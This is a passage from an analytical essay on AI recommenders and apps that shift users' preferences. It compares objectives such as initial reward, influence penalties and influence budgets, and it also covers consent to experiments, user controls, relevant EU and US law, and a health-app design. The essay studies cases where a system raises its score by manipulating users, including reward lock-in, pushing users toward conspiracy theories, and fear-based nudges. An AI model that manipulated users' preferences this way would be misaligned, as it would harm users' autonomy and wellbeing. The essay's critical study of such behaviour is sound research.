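Designers could ask which changes the user would endorse, instead of predicting what would have happened. This would allow Ruth's new love of jazz and could catch changes she resents. But her answer depends on when she gives it. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much users would regret the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. A system that turned Bob into a happy conspiracy theorist would pass this test because he would not regret the change, so the test is weakest where the influence has been most successful. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a stricter rule,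 which requires people to agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. This protects Bob, but it also rules out any change that people can appreciate only after going through it.

### Objectives built on these baselines

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or tends to favour doing nothing. The effects of building a baseline into the score are clearest in four of them.

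The initial-reward objective scores every action by the preferences the user had at the start:

Σₜ R(aₜ; θ₀).

A system with this objective can still change people, even though new preferences cannot raise its score. It leaves Bob alone if he starts with his natural preferences, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. If he then recovers by chance, it converts him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot with this objective could keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed in the first session. Updating the user model regularly might not help, because a client still in the same state would express the same preferences.

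The initial-reward objective can also lead a system to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it and score each step at −10. The initial-reward system still persuades him to become a poet and remain one, because it scores outcomes only by his original ambition.

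The natural-shifts objective lets the standard develop. At each step it uses the preferences the user would probably have had by then with an inactive system:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) R(aₜ; θ).

Here π₀ is the inactive system, and the probability P gives more weight to preferences that the user was more likely to develop. So a reading app for a ten-year-old could plan for the tastes of a typical twelve-year-old two years later. But the objective still ignores how the system's own actions affect the user. Derek would have kept his ambition without the system, so a system with this objective pushes him into poetry too. It also chooses clickbait at every step, because it scores each headline as if the user had never been disappointed by one.

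The constrained objective forbids influence outright. It maximises the scores users give at the time,

Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀),

where π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. In words, the user's preferences must be exactly as likely to take any given course as they would be with an inactive system. A system could still help in ways that leave preferences alone, for instance by finding a song that Ruth has asked for. The mixes of albums that hold a listener's taste still are an attempt at something similar. But almost anything a recommender shows will change some user's tastes slightly, and an exact limit leaves no room for that. It also forbids a tutor to make a pupil like mathematics. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy that satisfies this objective is to do nothing.

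Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every version of the user that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every reachable θ,

where EU(π; θ) is the total score that the policy can expect if a user with preferences θ judges all of it. To avoid always settling for inaction, they choose among the policies that pass one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is better for one version of the user and at least as good for all the others. The condition generalises Pettigrew's rule from single nudges to whole policies.

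This objective can allow useful influence. In another of their examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The Taylor who stays stuck, the one who becomes a cook and the one who becomes a teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. However, it has no basis for choosing between them, and its choice could in practice determine Taylor's career. Where the possible selves disagree more sharply, as Bob's do, the objective permits only inaction.

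The table lists what each objective recommends in four of their examples. Bob starts with his natural preferences. In the last example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge now but will be glad of it once she has more energy.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the time, many steps | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step | Nudge her |
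| Scores at the time, one step | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

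The last two rows look safe, but they are safe here because the system never does anything beyond its default.

Unambiguous desirability can also permit influence that seems wrong. In one example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. Since he always falls one short of his aim, he then drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy meets the criterion. But Charlie is now anxious and disappointed, and his own score for his situation falls from −1 to −5. No version objects because each judges the amount of water with its own level of worry held fixed, so none counts the worry the system added. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express meta-preferences, such as a wish not to be frightened into better habits.

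Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Both at first score a push at −100 and doing nothing at +10, then score further pushes at +100 after the first. Yet many people would accept the nudge to exercise and condemn the push towards conspiracy theories. An objective that uses only these scores and probabilities must treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, it would need information about how the influence works or which of the two selves has better judgement, and someone would have to decide what counts as better judgement. So I don't expect a cleverer formula alone to solve the problem, even with perfect knowledge of users.

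### A penalty tested on simulated users

A designer can penalise influence rather than forbid it. Carroll and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper by training a recommender on the equally weighted sum of three scores. The scores measured how well the chosen items fit the user's current preferences (ordinary engagement), the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. A system that increases engagement by changing users' preferences does badly on the last two scores.

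| Score, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Fit with initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Fit with random-recommender preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Both systems in the table planned many steps ahead. The one without the penalty engaged people with content that would have been worth almost nothing to them at the start. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. That is a large loss for a company, since even a system that planned only one step ahead, with no penalty, reached an engagement of 5.71.

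The experiment was designed so that the system could gain by changing users' tastes. All the users were simulated and started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could benefit from shifting users toward those tastes. The simulation also drew on an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be offered. Real users may be harder to influence, or the gain from influencing them may be smaller.

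The penalised system was also trained on the measures used to evaluate it, so its better scores show that the training worked but not that users were better off. Its content matched users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). This could mean that it protected users from manipulation, or that it failed to keep up with changes in what they wanted. Two thirds of its objective came from preferences that users either no longer held or had never held.

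A real company could not read its users' preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the test with a model of users learned from logs. A system trained on this model with the penalty still did well with the actual simulated users, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures. The model was less reliable for evaluation. It estimated the unpenalised system's fit with initial preferences at 1.28 and with random-recommender preferences at 2.05, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09. It ranked the systems correctly, but a company that relied on its absolute figures would have thought the unpenalised system much safer than it was.

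### An influence budget

With a penalty, a system can still change users a great deal if the extra engagement is worth it. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits instead. They define the influence at time t as the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline system:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

A policy is acceptable only if Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B. The limit δ caps the influence at each step, and B caps the total influence over the whole period.

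Suppose the measure is how often Ruth picks jazz when she chooses freely. If she would pick it 30% of the time under the baseline and picks it 36% of the time with the app, the gap that week is 0.06, which is within the per-step limit of δ = 0.1. If the gap lasts ten weeks, it adds up to 0.6, which counts against the budget.

Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control how fast preferences change, but the formula caps their distance from the baseline rather than their change from week to week. Ruth's share of jazz could go from ten points above the baseline to ten points below it within a week without breaking the limit. The formula also compares averages, so if the app were equally likely to raise or lower her share by 20 points, the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would correct this.

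The cumulative limit counts a lasting change again at every step. This suits a harmful habit, which does more damage the longer it lasts. But a small, permanent and welcome change will eventually exceed any fixed limit, while a large shift in the final week adds little to the total, even if it lasts for years afterwards. Such a limit also measures only the size of a change, so a lie and a good explanation that move Ruth equally far count the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one under which the system must not be expected to make users' factual beliefs less accurate.

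They leave the values of δ and B open, along with the baseline and the measure of distance. Any values would be hard to enforce because nobody can observe preferences directly. One method they suggest is to compare what people choose in a fixed situation. A company could randomly assign some users to the baseline system and later offer both groups the same free choice. If about a third of people pick jazz, measuring the difference to within one percentage point would take nearly 17,000 users in each group. With 1,000 in each, the margin of error would be about four points, too wide to detect many of the shifts a budget is supposed to limit.

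Even a very large test would measure only the average influence on a group. Ruth cannot use both systems at once, so a personal budget would depend on a model's estimate of what she would otherwise have wanted. The 2022 simulation shows how far off such an estimate can be, even in a world much simpler than ours. Asking her more often might improve the estimate, but Kanwal and Tran themselves regard elicitation as an intervention, so asking could itself use up some of the budget.

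An influence budget is therefore more realistic as a limit on a whole service than as a separate limit for each user. A regulator or an internal review team could require a company to keep a baseline group and investigate when the gap between that group and other users grows too large. Because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, the reviewers would also have to look separately at groups that are likely to respond differently.

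### Charging exploration to the budget

Kanwal and Tran do not discuss exploration, but their formula covers it. The formula compares everything the system does with everything the baseline would have done, whatever the reason for each action, so it counts any change a test song makes to Ruth's taste.

Tests should not be exempt from limits on influence, even if a company runs them to learn about users rather than to steer them. The effect on Ruth is the same whatever the purpose, and many interventions do both, as the jazz album on her home screen did. An exemption would also let the company exert more influence by describing more of its recommendations as tests.

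Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's app has a cumulative budget of 0.5 over ten weeks and a per-step limit of 0.1. One version never explores. It gradually narrows her listening, and the gap grows by 0.01 a week, from 0.01 to 0.10. It never exceeds the per-step limit, but the total of 0.55 is over budget.

A second version plays her a lot of unfamiliar music in the first two weeks, which causes a gap of 0.08 each week. It can then estimate her taste better and offers a wider selection, and the gap falls to 0.03 in each of the remaining eight weeks. The total is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, so this version stays within budget even though the gaps caused by its tests count in full.

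If the two test weeks are exempt, the company's official total is only 0.24, and it can double the gap in the other eight weeks to 0.06. The official total then rises to 0.48, but the actual total is 0.64, more than in the version without exploration.

The example assumes that exploration reduces later narrowing. Lankireddy and colleagues' model suggests that it can, but a company would have to check this for its own users. If tests only added to the influence, the budget would rightly discourage them.

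The baseline also affects how heavily exploration is penalised. If influence is measured against Ruth's initial preferences, every change that a test causes counts in full. Two weeks of random songs would carry no penalty if the baseline were a random recommender, because she would have heard random songs anyway. A company that wants to explore freely has a reason to prefer the random baseline, so it should not be allowed to choose between them.

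Another difficulty is that nobody knows how much of the budget a test will use until it has run. The company could set aside enough for the worst plausible result and release whatever the test did not use. That reserve would be tiny for a fado song but large for a message designed to make people feel guilty, and the company might decide that the information from the second test was not worth it.

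A penalty for changing users' preferences would still miss some objectionable tests. The guilt message that Amira ignored was disrespectful, but it would not be penalised because it did not change her preferences.

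## Consent, questions and user control

Ruth could have refused the guilt messages if the fitness company had asked her first. A limit on a system's objective protects users without involving them, while consent, questions and settings let users decide some of what the system learns and how. These controls usually leave the company with less information and take up users' time, so the protection depends heavily on how many people use them.

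### The Facebook emotion study

The best-known dispute over consent to online experiments concerns Facebook's news feed. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one researcher from Facebook and two from Cornell University, altered the feeds of 689,003 people. For one group, Facebook hid each post containing positive words with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. For another group, it did the same to posts containing negative words. For two control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

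People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and about one more negative word per 2,500. They also wrote 3.3% fewer words than the control group. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive posts. The researchers called this emotional contagion, but word counts are a rough measure of mood, since someone may leave out a cheerful remark simply because their friends seem gloomy.

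The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* quotes a clause that lists "research" among the internal uses of people's data. But Forbes reported in 2014 that Facebook had added that word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if the clause had been there earlier, accepting it would have been weak consent, because it didn't explain what the study involved and users could refuse only by staying off Facebook.

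According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, the critics' other main complaint was that nobody outside the project had meaningfully reviewed its ethics. Cornell's review board had decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) wrote on behalf of the journal that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US policy that protects people in research, but was concerned that the study may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. One of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, report that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

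Facebook could have asked users for consent and still had enough participants for its experiment. The main effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, and a standard calculation shows that detecting an effect of that size takes about 39,000 people per group, or 157,000 across the four groups. If only one person in twenty had agreed, Facebook would have had to ask about three million people, a small fraction of its users.

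Asking for consent would still have made the results less informative, because volunteers may differ from other users, and people who know that someone is altering their feed may react differently. For sensitive topics, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends either informed consent or, if telling people in advance would distort the result, an explanation afterwards. People who are told afterwards cannot refuse to take part, but they at least learn what happened and can complain.

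### Experiments that no person designs

Unlike the Facebook researchers, who chose their conditions and stopped after a week, a bandit algorithm selects tests automatically and may run indefinitely. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting*, treat this kind of exploration as experimentation on people and apply three principles from research ethics to it. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising their risk, and justice means distributing the risk fairly.

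Bird and colleagues also question whether the usual safeguards work for such systems. These safeguards might fail because a consent form describes a planned treatment, and there is no complete list of treatments when an algorithm writes its own messages. Similarly, an ethics board that approves a protocol may have little idea what the system will be trying a few months later.

Automated exploration is now routine. Huang and Weinstein (2025) explain in *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* that the delivery company uses bandits because an ordinary A/B test keeps sending a fixed share of users to the worse version until its planned end date. Bandits move people off that version sooner, which is good for them but makes it harder to tell them how long the test will last or what their chances are of getting each version.

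Some exploration could not work with individual consent because the people it is meant to stop would opt out. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learns how to respond to suspected automated accounts, for example by showing a puzzle or blocking a request. It keeps exploring because the people who run these accounts adapt. In tests on live users, it cut abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook without measurable harm to ordinary use. However, an innocent user may also have to solve a puzzle partly to provide data, so the company should keep such tests mild and make mistakes easy to appeal.

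Exploration can also have built-in limits. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, describes a recommender that acts as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to put a client's interests first. It may never recommend an option that, on the information it has, is worse on average than what the user would have chosen alone. Its designers prove that it can still learn to make the best recommendations in the long run. A rule like this protects Ruth from a song that the app predicts she will like less than her own pick. It would not protect her from messages that make her feel guilty if the system measured success only by completed runs, because such messages might well increase those.

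### The case for routine testing

A company that releases an untested design is also imposing it on its users. Meyer (2015) argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that responsible companies should continually test their products and policies. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of being more suspicious of a company that randomly gives people version A or B than of one that gives everyone A without checking whether it works.

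Researchers disagree about how common this illusion is. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people often accepted either of two policies for everyone but objected to an experiment comparing them (summarised by Bownds, 2019, in *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*). Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) identified a problem in the statistical analysis in *Experimentation Aversion*. When they corrected it, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition. A later team also judged the aversion neither general nor robust, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that this team reproduced it when they directly repeated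 the original study.

Asking everyone's permission to compare two button colours would waste their time. But Meyer's argument defends random assignment, which is different from keeping experiments secret. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that when judging experiments on social media, nearly 40% of users value transparency above any other factor, including the purpose of the research and its effect on users.

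US research rules generally do not count purely internal tests as research, because they are not meant to produce general knowledge (Petrie-Flom Center, 2014). Google's comparison of 41 shades of blue, to see which got more clicks on advertisements, was therefore not research in the legal sense. Facebook was criticised because it published its results. This gives companies that want to avoid criticism an incentive to run the same tests without publishing, which does not protect users.

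Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* that company tests rarely go through an ethics review. They discuss Benbunan-Fich's earlier proposal that companies ask for consent as websites do for cookies, and that an independent board hear users' complaints. The board seems more promising, because a consent request for every test would probably teach people to click "accept" without reading. Companies should therefore save such requests for tests that people might reasonably refuse.

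### Micro-randomised trials

Researchers in mobile health test their apps on people several times a day, with their consent. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomised trial in 2015 because theories of behaviour rarely specify exactly when an app should intervene. This kind of trial randomly assigns each person repeatedly, whereas an ordinary trial does so only once, for instance to an app or to no app. Researchers can then estimate whether a given message works at a given moment.

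*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes data from 37 adults over 42 days in the first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. The researchers first set decision points, the moments at which the app could act. Each participant had up to five a day, roughly two and a half hours apart and at times the participant chose, for a total of up to 210.

At each decision point, the app checked whether the person was available. If its sensors detected that someone was already walking, it sent nothing, and the researchers left that moment out of the comparison. Designers can use the same check to avoid sending messages to people who are driving or have paused the app.

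If the person was available, the app randomly sent a walking suggestion (30% of the time), a suggestion to interrupt sitting (30%) or nothing (40%). These probabilities also limited the burden, since someone who was always available would get an average of three suggestions a day. The researchers then compared how many steps people took in the 30 minutes after each option.

In the half hour after each message, a suggestion to walk or to interrupt sitting added 35 steps on average, or 14%, which could have been due to chance. Walking suggestions alone added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect. Suggestions increased steps by 66% at first, but the effect faded over the six weeks. These figures do not show whether people walked more over the whole day.

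HeartSteps had 37 participants, whom an ordinary trial would have split into groups of 18 and 19. It could instead compare each person with themselves, and it had 7,770 decision points, minus those when people were unavailable. Still, *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms* excluded ten of the 37 from its analysis because they had never interacted with the app.

Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describe a later trial, HeartSteps II, in which a learning algorithm does the randomising. The researchers planned for 96 inactive, overweight adults to use the app for a year, after a first week of only wearing an activity tracker. Participants again chose five times a day for walking suggestions. Separately, the tracker checked every five minutes whether the wearer had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes.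 If so, the app could randomly send a suggestion to get up.

A learning algorithm raises the probability of sending messages that seem to work. If a probability reaches 0% or 100%, the log loses the overlap that later analysis requires. Designers can prevent this by keeping the probability within fixed limits. With limits of 20% and 80%, for example, someone who is available at all five decision points would get between one and four suggestions a day on average. The drawback is that the app sometimes sends a message that is predicted to be useless and sometimes withholds one that is predicted to help.

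HeartSteps II also gave participants some control over their goals. Each week, the app set a target for moderate or vigorous activity 20 minutes above what the person had achieved the previous week, up to 150 minutes. Participants could raise or lower this target. Someone who managed 70 minutes would get a target of 90, and if illness kept them to 10 minutes the following week, the next target would fall to 30.

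*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* reports that all participants gave informed consent, using a procedure that an ethics board approved before anyone joined. Participants agreed to a procedure rather than each message, which partly solves the problem of consenting to an algorithm whose choices nobody can list in advance. *Use of a Smartphone App to Increase Physical Activity Levels* describes another trial that handled this problem well by telling people that they were joining an adaptive trial and might be randomised again if the first version did not work for them or they did not use it.

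This kind of consent is meaningful only if the algorithm sends the kinds of messages that people agreed to. A participant's consent to "suggestions to walk" does not cover messages telling her she has let herself down.

### Asking people or watching them

A system that needs information about its user can ask for it or infer it from behaviour. Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021), in *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*, compared people's reactions to the two methods. They randomly assigned some participants to a 20-item personality questionnaire and others to a form for choosing which smartphone data to share. Both groups then used a mental health app for a week. Of the 218 people who finished the study, including a control group, 90.4% said they would rather fill in a questionnaire than share phone data.

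People were also selective about what they shared. Of those given the form, 72.8% offered their battery level and 71.7% their step count, but only 34% offered noise levels from the microphone and 25% their call history. The questionnaire took a median of 142 seconds and the form 102 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The way people supplied their data had no detectable effect on how much they used the app.

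The experiment cannot show which method gives better advice, because the recommendations were not personalised. The researchers told participants that they were, and revealed the truth afterwards. The deception avoided one complication, since personalised recommendations might have suited some people better than others. Participants believed in personalisation that did not exist, so users' impression of being understood is poor evidence that a system models them well.

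Pieritz and colleagues also varied how much the app guided people. One group got a recommended activity by email each day, while another got a general reminder and chose for themselves. Of all participants, 77.9% said they preferred to have the app choose. Yet those who chose for themselves completed a median of 19 activities, compared with 7 in the guided group, and rated them more highly.

The instructions may explain much of the gap, so this may be weaker evidence for letting people choose than it looks. Everyone had to complete at least one activity a day for a week, and the guided group's median was seven, the required minimum. People in that group may have treated the email as the day's task and stopped when it was done. The sample was also unusually persistent. Of 700 people who registered, 353 installed the app, and the analysis excluded anyone who used it for fewer than four days.

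An intake form can collect information that behaviour does not reveal, such as an injury or a dislike of being compared with others. But the answers go out of date, and a long form may add little. The 26-minute survey in the relationship-advice trial, for example, did not make people find the chatbot's advice more useful. Clarifying questions come later, when the answers matter, so the system can ask fewer of them. But they interrupt the user and, like any question, can shape the preferences they are meant to uncover.

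Asking is clearly the better way to learn what somebody finds acceptable. Suppose that sending Ruth a guilt-inducing message after a missed run would raise her chance of running the next evening from 40% to 55%. To detect that difference with the usual confidence, the app would need about 170 evenings with the message and 170 without. If she misses one run a week, the test would take six and a half years, and the company still would not know whether she minded the message, which it could learn in a few seconds by asking her.

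### Settings, profiles and resets

Controls that let users adjust a system give them more say than a one-off question does, but take more work. Andriella and colleagues warn that customising a robot requires effort and training, and disadvantages people who lack time, confidence or technical skill. If a company responds to every complaint by adding another setting, it may mostly protect expert users.

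Few studies report how many people use such controls. In the X experiment, about a quarter of the active US users had been using the chronological feed when the study began. Most used the algorithmic feed, although switching was easy. Some of them will have preferred it and others will never have considered the choice, but the usage figure does not show how many were in each group.

Controls can also be ineffective for people who find them. In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, published a study of YouTube's feedback buttons based on data from 22,722 volunteers. Compared with doing nothing, telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The "dislike" button prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%. Someone who presses "not interested" and keeps getting similar videos may reasonably conclude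 that controls are pointless.

An editable user model shows people what the system has inferred about them and lets them correct it. Ruth could then delete the label "responds to guilt", but this would only work if the system bases its choices on that label. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that some AI assistants keep a readable profile, while others compress user information into numbers that nobody can read. They add that even a hidden model shows in the assistant's behaviour. If a company offers a readable summary on top of a hidden model, it should check that editing the summary changes that behaviour.

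People also want help in deciding what to change. Alves, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making*, showed 12 people mock-ups of a tool that records how somebody uses an interface. Most could spot possible improvements from the data alone, such as a map of clicks. But most preferred the system to suggest a new layout, use the data to explain it, and leave the final decision to them. This was a small interview study with invented data, so it shows which ideas appealed to people but not whether they would use them. A fitness app could apply this approach by telling Ruth that 18 of her last 24 runs were after six o'clock and asking whether to move her reminders to the evening.

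Users could also decide how much a system explores. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes a study in which over 600 people picked a film to watch from lists with different amounts of exploration. One or two unfamiliar options were usually fine because people could ignore them, but a list full of them could be a disaster.

Such a setting slows down learning. Suppose Ruth plays 20 songs a day and allows one in ten to be unfamiliar. The app would then need almost six months to collect the 350 plays of a new genre required for a firm comparison. An app that split her listening evenly between two genres could finish in five weeks. The delay is reasonable, since nothing urgent depends on the answer.

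A reset deletes what a system has inferred about a user so that it can start again. TikTok and Instagram both let users reset their recommendations. This can help someone whose user model is wrong or outdated, such as the Netflix customer who saw only science fiction. It does not undo changes in the person, and someone who has come to like what the app promoted may quickly train the new model to resemble the old one. The system also has to explore more after a reset because it has lost its data. Users should therefore be able to delete a single inference without losing the rest.

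### What the law requires

The European Union legally requires some of these controls. Article 27 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. If there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. Small companies are generally exempt.

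Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Platforms do not have to make this version the default. A feed without profiling can still favour some content, as the experiments with chronological feeds showed.

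Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of a feed without profiling. The apps went back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled that this broke the Digital Services Act. It ordered Meta to preserve the choices of users in the Netherlands and make the option easier to reach, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The ruling came in preliminary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

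The case shows how much a default can weaken a right. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice ten times a day to keep it in effect. If the choice were saved, the company would lose some engagement data, but users would have to choose only once.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

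The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company cannot defend itself just by saying that an algorithm found the technique on its own. It also applies to tests on real users, because the Act's exemption for pre-market research excludes testing in real-world conditions. But the threshold of significant harm is high, so a message that makes Ruth feel guilty and go for a run would probably be legal, while a system that pushed someone with an eating disorder to exercise to the point of injury might not be.

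Several US states have focused on children. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors feeds selected using their personal data unless a parent consents. It exempts posts that a minor has expressly requested, such as those from an account they follow. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the feed rules stand but blocked a separate rule about hiding the number of "likes". The statute initially covers users a company knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, it also requires companies to make a reasonable effort to establish users' ages.

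New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, similarly requires parental consent. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after the final version. Both states give the decision to parents, which protects a child from a feed that is hard to leave but does not give the child a say. Checking ages means collecting more data, possibly about adults too.

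None of these laws would clearly stop a fitness company from randomly sending guilt messages to adults. The rules about feeds do not cover its messages, and the manipulation ban applies only when significant harm is likely. The company therefore has to set most of its own limits.

### A design for a health-coaching app

Suppose the company rebuilds Ruth's app and wants to learn when to remind her, what to say and how ambitious her goals should be. It can sort these questions by how much a mistake would harm her and whether she can answer them herself.

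A running app should ask its user about her aims and limits. A short form at the start asks how often she wants to run, which hours are off limits, whether she has any injuries, whether swimming counts, and which kinds of message she does not want. The last question matters most for her autonomy, so the form should describe each kind neutrally and, by default, turn off messages that use guilt or compare her with other people. The app repeats the questions every three months, or sooner if she stops running, because her answers may change.

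The app needs to record only her runs, their times, and whether she opens or dismisses a reminder. It does not need her messages, her contacts or a constant record of her location. A page in the app lists what it has inferred, such as "prefers evenings", with a button to correct or delete each item. Before changing her schedule, the app shows her the evidence and lets her decide.

A randomised test is a good way to find out whether reminders help, since Ruth cannot easily tell for herself and is unlikely to be hurt by either a friendly reminder or silence. The company could ask for volunteers with a short notice: "For nine weeks, when you miss a run, we'll decide at random whether to remind you. This helps us find out if reminders work. You can stop at any time and keep using the app." People who decline get whatever reminders they have chosen.

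On the evening of a missed run, at an hour Ruth has picked, the app decides whether to send her a reminder. She counts as unavailable if she has marked herself as ill, is already exercising or has paused the app. Otherwise she has a 50% chance of getting a reminder, with a limit of two reminders a week. If 30% of people run without a reminder and 34% with one, the standard formula gives a sample size of about 4,260 evenings in total. With 500 volunteers who each miss one run a week, that takes about nine weeks. If one user in five volunteers, the company has to ask 2,500 people.

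Each volunteer goes without a reminder on four or five evenings and loses less than a fifth of a run on average. The company learns whether reminders work for people who volunteer, though they may work less well for others. Nine evenings are far too few to tell whether reminders work for Ruth, so the app should follow her preference after the test. The volunteers who agree could also form a comparison group for measuring the app's influence on its users, which an influence budget would require.

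The company should never run some tests, even if nobody would object to the wording of the consent form. It should not look for the moods or times of day at which people find it hardest to refuse, exaggerate health risks to see who gets frightened, withhold safety warnings from a control group, or try out ways to make cancelling harder. It could not use the results without wronging people, so they are not worth having. An algorithm that writes its own messages needs the same limits, and a person should approve each new type of message before any user gets it.

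Some people want a stern coach. The company can offer one as a setting, with sample messages, and let Ruth turn it on and off. The company could then compare stern messages among people who chose the setting and agreed to the test. The test would not show how well guilt works on everybody else, but the company would have no good use for that knowledge.
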